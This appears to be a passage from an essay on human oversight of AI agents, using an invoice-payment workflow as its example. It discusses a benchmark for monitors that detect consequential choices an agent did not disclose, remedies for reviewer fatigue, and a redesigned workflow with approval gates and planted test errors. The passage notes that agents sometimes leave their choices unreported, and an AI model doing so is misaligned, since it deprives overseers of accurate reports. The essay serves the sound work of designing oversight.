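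Alerts are more useful when the most important come first. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring software can spot consequential choices that an agent didn't point out to the user, and find the evidence for them. A good monitor might alert the clerk that the agent had assumed the bank details on an invoice were genuine. The benchmark tests only the software, so it doesn't show whether office workers would respond well to the alerts. Because agents are bad at conveying urgency, the office should rank alerts by fixed criteria, such as the amount of money at risk and whether anyone can recover it. Occasionally checking low-ranked alerts would show whether any important ones had been ranked too low.

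Someone also has to be responsible for acting on them. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) concludes from interviews that much of this responsibility should move to the departments that use the agents. Agents produce too many events for a separate governance team to follow, although some central oversight should probably remain.

A named owner needs permission to change the workflow, time to maintain it, and a deputy who understands it. Without these, the owner would be like the bankers who had to explain loan refusals they couldn't overturn.

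### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's remedies

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight degrades the overseer, then list remedies. These include adding friction at important moments, choosing which decisions need a person, monitoring reviewers, providing training, managing workload and designing the reviewer's job. Few have been tested directly with people overseeing agents.

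| Remedy | In the accounts office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may do without approval | The workflow can't pay unconfirmed accounts | From agents: small studies of approval gates |
| Review related actions together | The clerk checks a week's payments as one list | From agents: indirect, from the experiment on spacing checks |
| Record one's own judgement first | The clerk writes "pay" or "query" before seeing the workflow's decision | Borrowed from research on AI advice |
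| Plant test errors | The payment list sometimes includes a fake overcharge | Borrowed from fields such as airport security |
| Track review times and approval rates | The office looks for signs that reviewers have stopped reading | Borrowed from research on medical alerts and AI advice |
| Take breaks and rotate reviewers | Two clerks take turns | Borrowed from research on attention and fatigue |
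| Practise regularly without AI | The clerk matches a few invoices by hand each week | Borrowed from research on automation and skill |
| Remove output targets that punish careful review | Managers don't rank clerks by invoices cleared per hour | Borrowed from research on human oversight |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose two new measurements: whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They recommend combining several remedies. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits are especially useful together because they don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

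Invoices with planted errors would give the clerk's manager better information than an approval rate, because the manager would know which ones the clerk should reject. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. The accounts office would have to make sure the workflow could never pay a planted invoice, even if the clerk approved it.

### Friction, surveillance and speed

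Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to discourage overreliance, so people may dislike features that help them. A clerk who must write down a judgement before every payment will soon type "pay" without thinking. It would be better to ask for a judgement on only a handful of invoices and show the clerk how often it differed from the workflow's decision.

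Monitoring reviewers creates a conflict between clerk and employer. Records of how long a clerk spends on each payment could help the office notice fatigue, but a manager could also use them in a performance review. The records also become less informative once they affect someone's job, because a clerk who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave each payment open while doing something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge both risks without resolving them. One compromise is to measure how many planted errors the whole office misses, delete individual review times after a short period, and bar managers from using either measure to rate staff.

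The employer's interest in speed may be the hardest obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents. Managers see the time spent on careful review every week but rarely see the mistakes it prevents. If they want clerks to check properly, they have to set aside time for it and give up some of the savings from automation. They are more likely to agree if the design requires little checking time.

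### The invoice workflow, redesigned

Suppose the accounts office rebuilds the clerk's workflow with these choices in mind:

1. An AI step reads the supplier, invoice number, amount, order number and bank account.
2. The workflow looks up the order in the purchasing system. It holds the invoice if it finds no order or has already paid that invoice.
3. It holds any invoice more than 2% above or below the order, using the condition |invoice − order| ÷ order > 0.02.
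4. It holds any invoice whose bank account isn't on a list of accounts that somebody has confirmed by phone.
5. It asks the clerk to approve any payment over £5,000.
6. Every Friday, it lists the week's payments beside their orders, with the largest differences first. A separate spreadsheet calculates the differences. The clerk releases the list, and can still cancel each payment until its due date.

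The clerk owns the workflow, and a colleague is the deputy. The clerk can change the tolerance without asking anyone, but the finance director must also approve any change to the bank-account rule. This limits the clerk's control, but no one person should be able to both remove a fraud check and release the payments.

| How workers lose control | Design response | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
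| The plan omits an unstated rule | An editable plan, with some steps assigned to people | 16 researchers felt better able to steer with Cocoa | More time spent planning |
| The worker doesn't understand the build | Guided building and a page of named rules | 20 people did better with guidance than with unreliable automation; 12 judged wrong answers best from a list of requirements | Slower building and reading |
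| A trial misses a silent fault | Saved test cases that the workflow should hold | Indirect: 36 people's own checks missed silent defects | Somebody must know which cases to write |
| People approve without reading | Gates for costly or irreversible actions, and grouped review | 12 people tried Magentic-UI; 48 tried spaced checks | Small mistakes may get through |
| The agent asks at the wrong times | Adaptive check-ins with hard constraints | Hedwig, with simulated developers only | It may learn from careless approvals |
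| Important alerts get lost | Ranking by money at risk and reversibility | A benchmark for monitors, without an office trial | Low-ranked faults may stay hidden |
| Nobody can reverse a mistake | Version history and delayed payments | Users asked for similar features | Suppliers may wait longer |
| Workers lose the skill to take over | Regular practice and recording a judgement first | Borrowed from other fields | Less time saved |
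| The responsible person can't change anything | A named owner with editing rights and time | Interviews in public-sector organisations | Training and a deputy |

The invented figures used earlier give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the workflow holds 10 of 100 invoices a week and the clerk spends six minutes on each one held. The Friday list takes another 10 minutes. The clerk also spends 30 minutes matching five random invoices by hand, recording a decision on each before seeing the workflow's. That totals 100 minutes a week, compared with 600 for matching everything by hand and 400 for checking every match. At 40p a minute, plus 2p to run the workflow, each invoice costs 42p. Checking one match in ten costs 18p per invoice, or £1.98 once missed overcharges are included.

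The redesign would have given the office several chances to catch Harlow's overcharge. The test invoices should have exposed the faulty condition before the workflow went live. If they hadn't, the first Friday list would have shown £1,100 beside £1,000 near the top, in time for the clerk to stop the payment.

Some faults would still get through. If the AI step misread a £1,100 invoice as £1,010, the condition and the Friday list would both use the wrong figure. The clerk matches only five invoices by hand from the original documents, so they would have a 5% chance of catching that mistake. If the office had another rule as familiar as phoning new suppliers, the workflow would not apply it until somebody thought to mention it.
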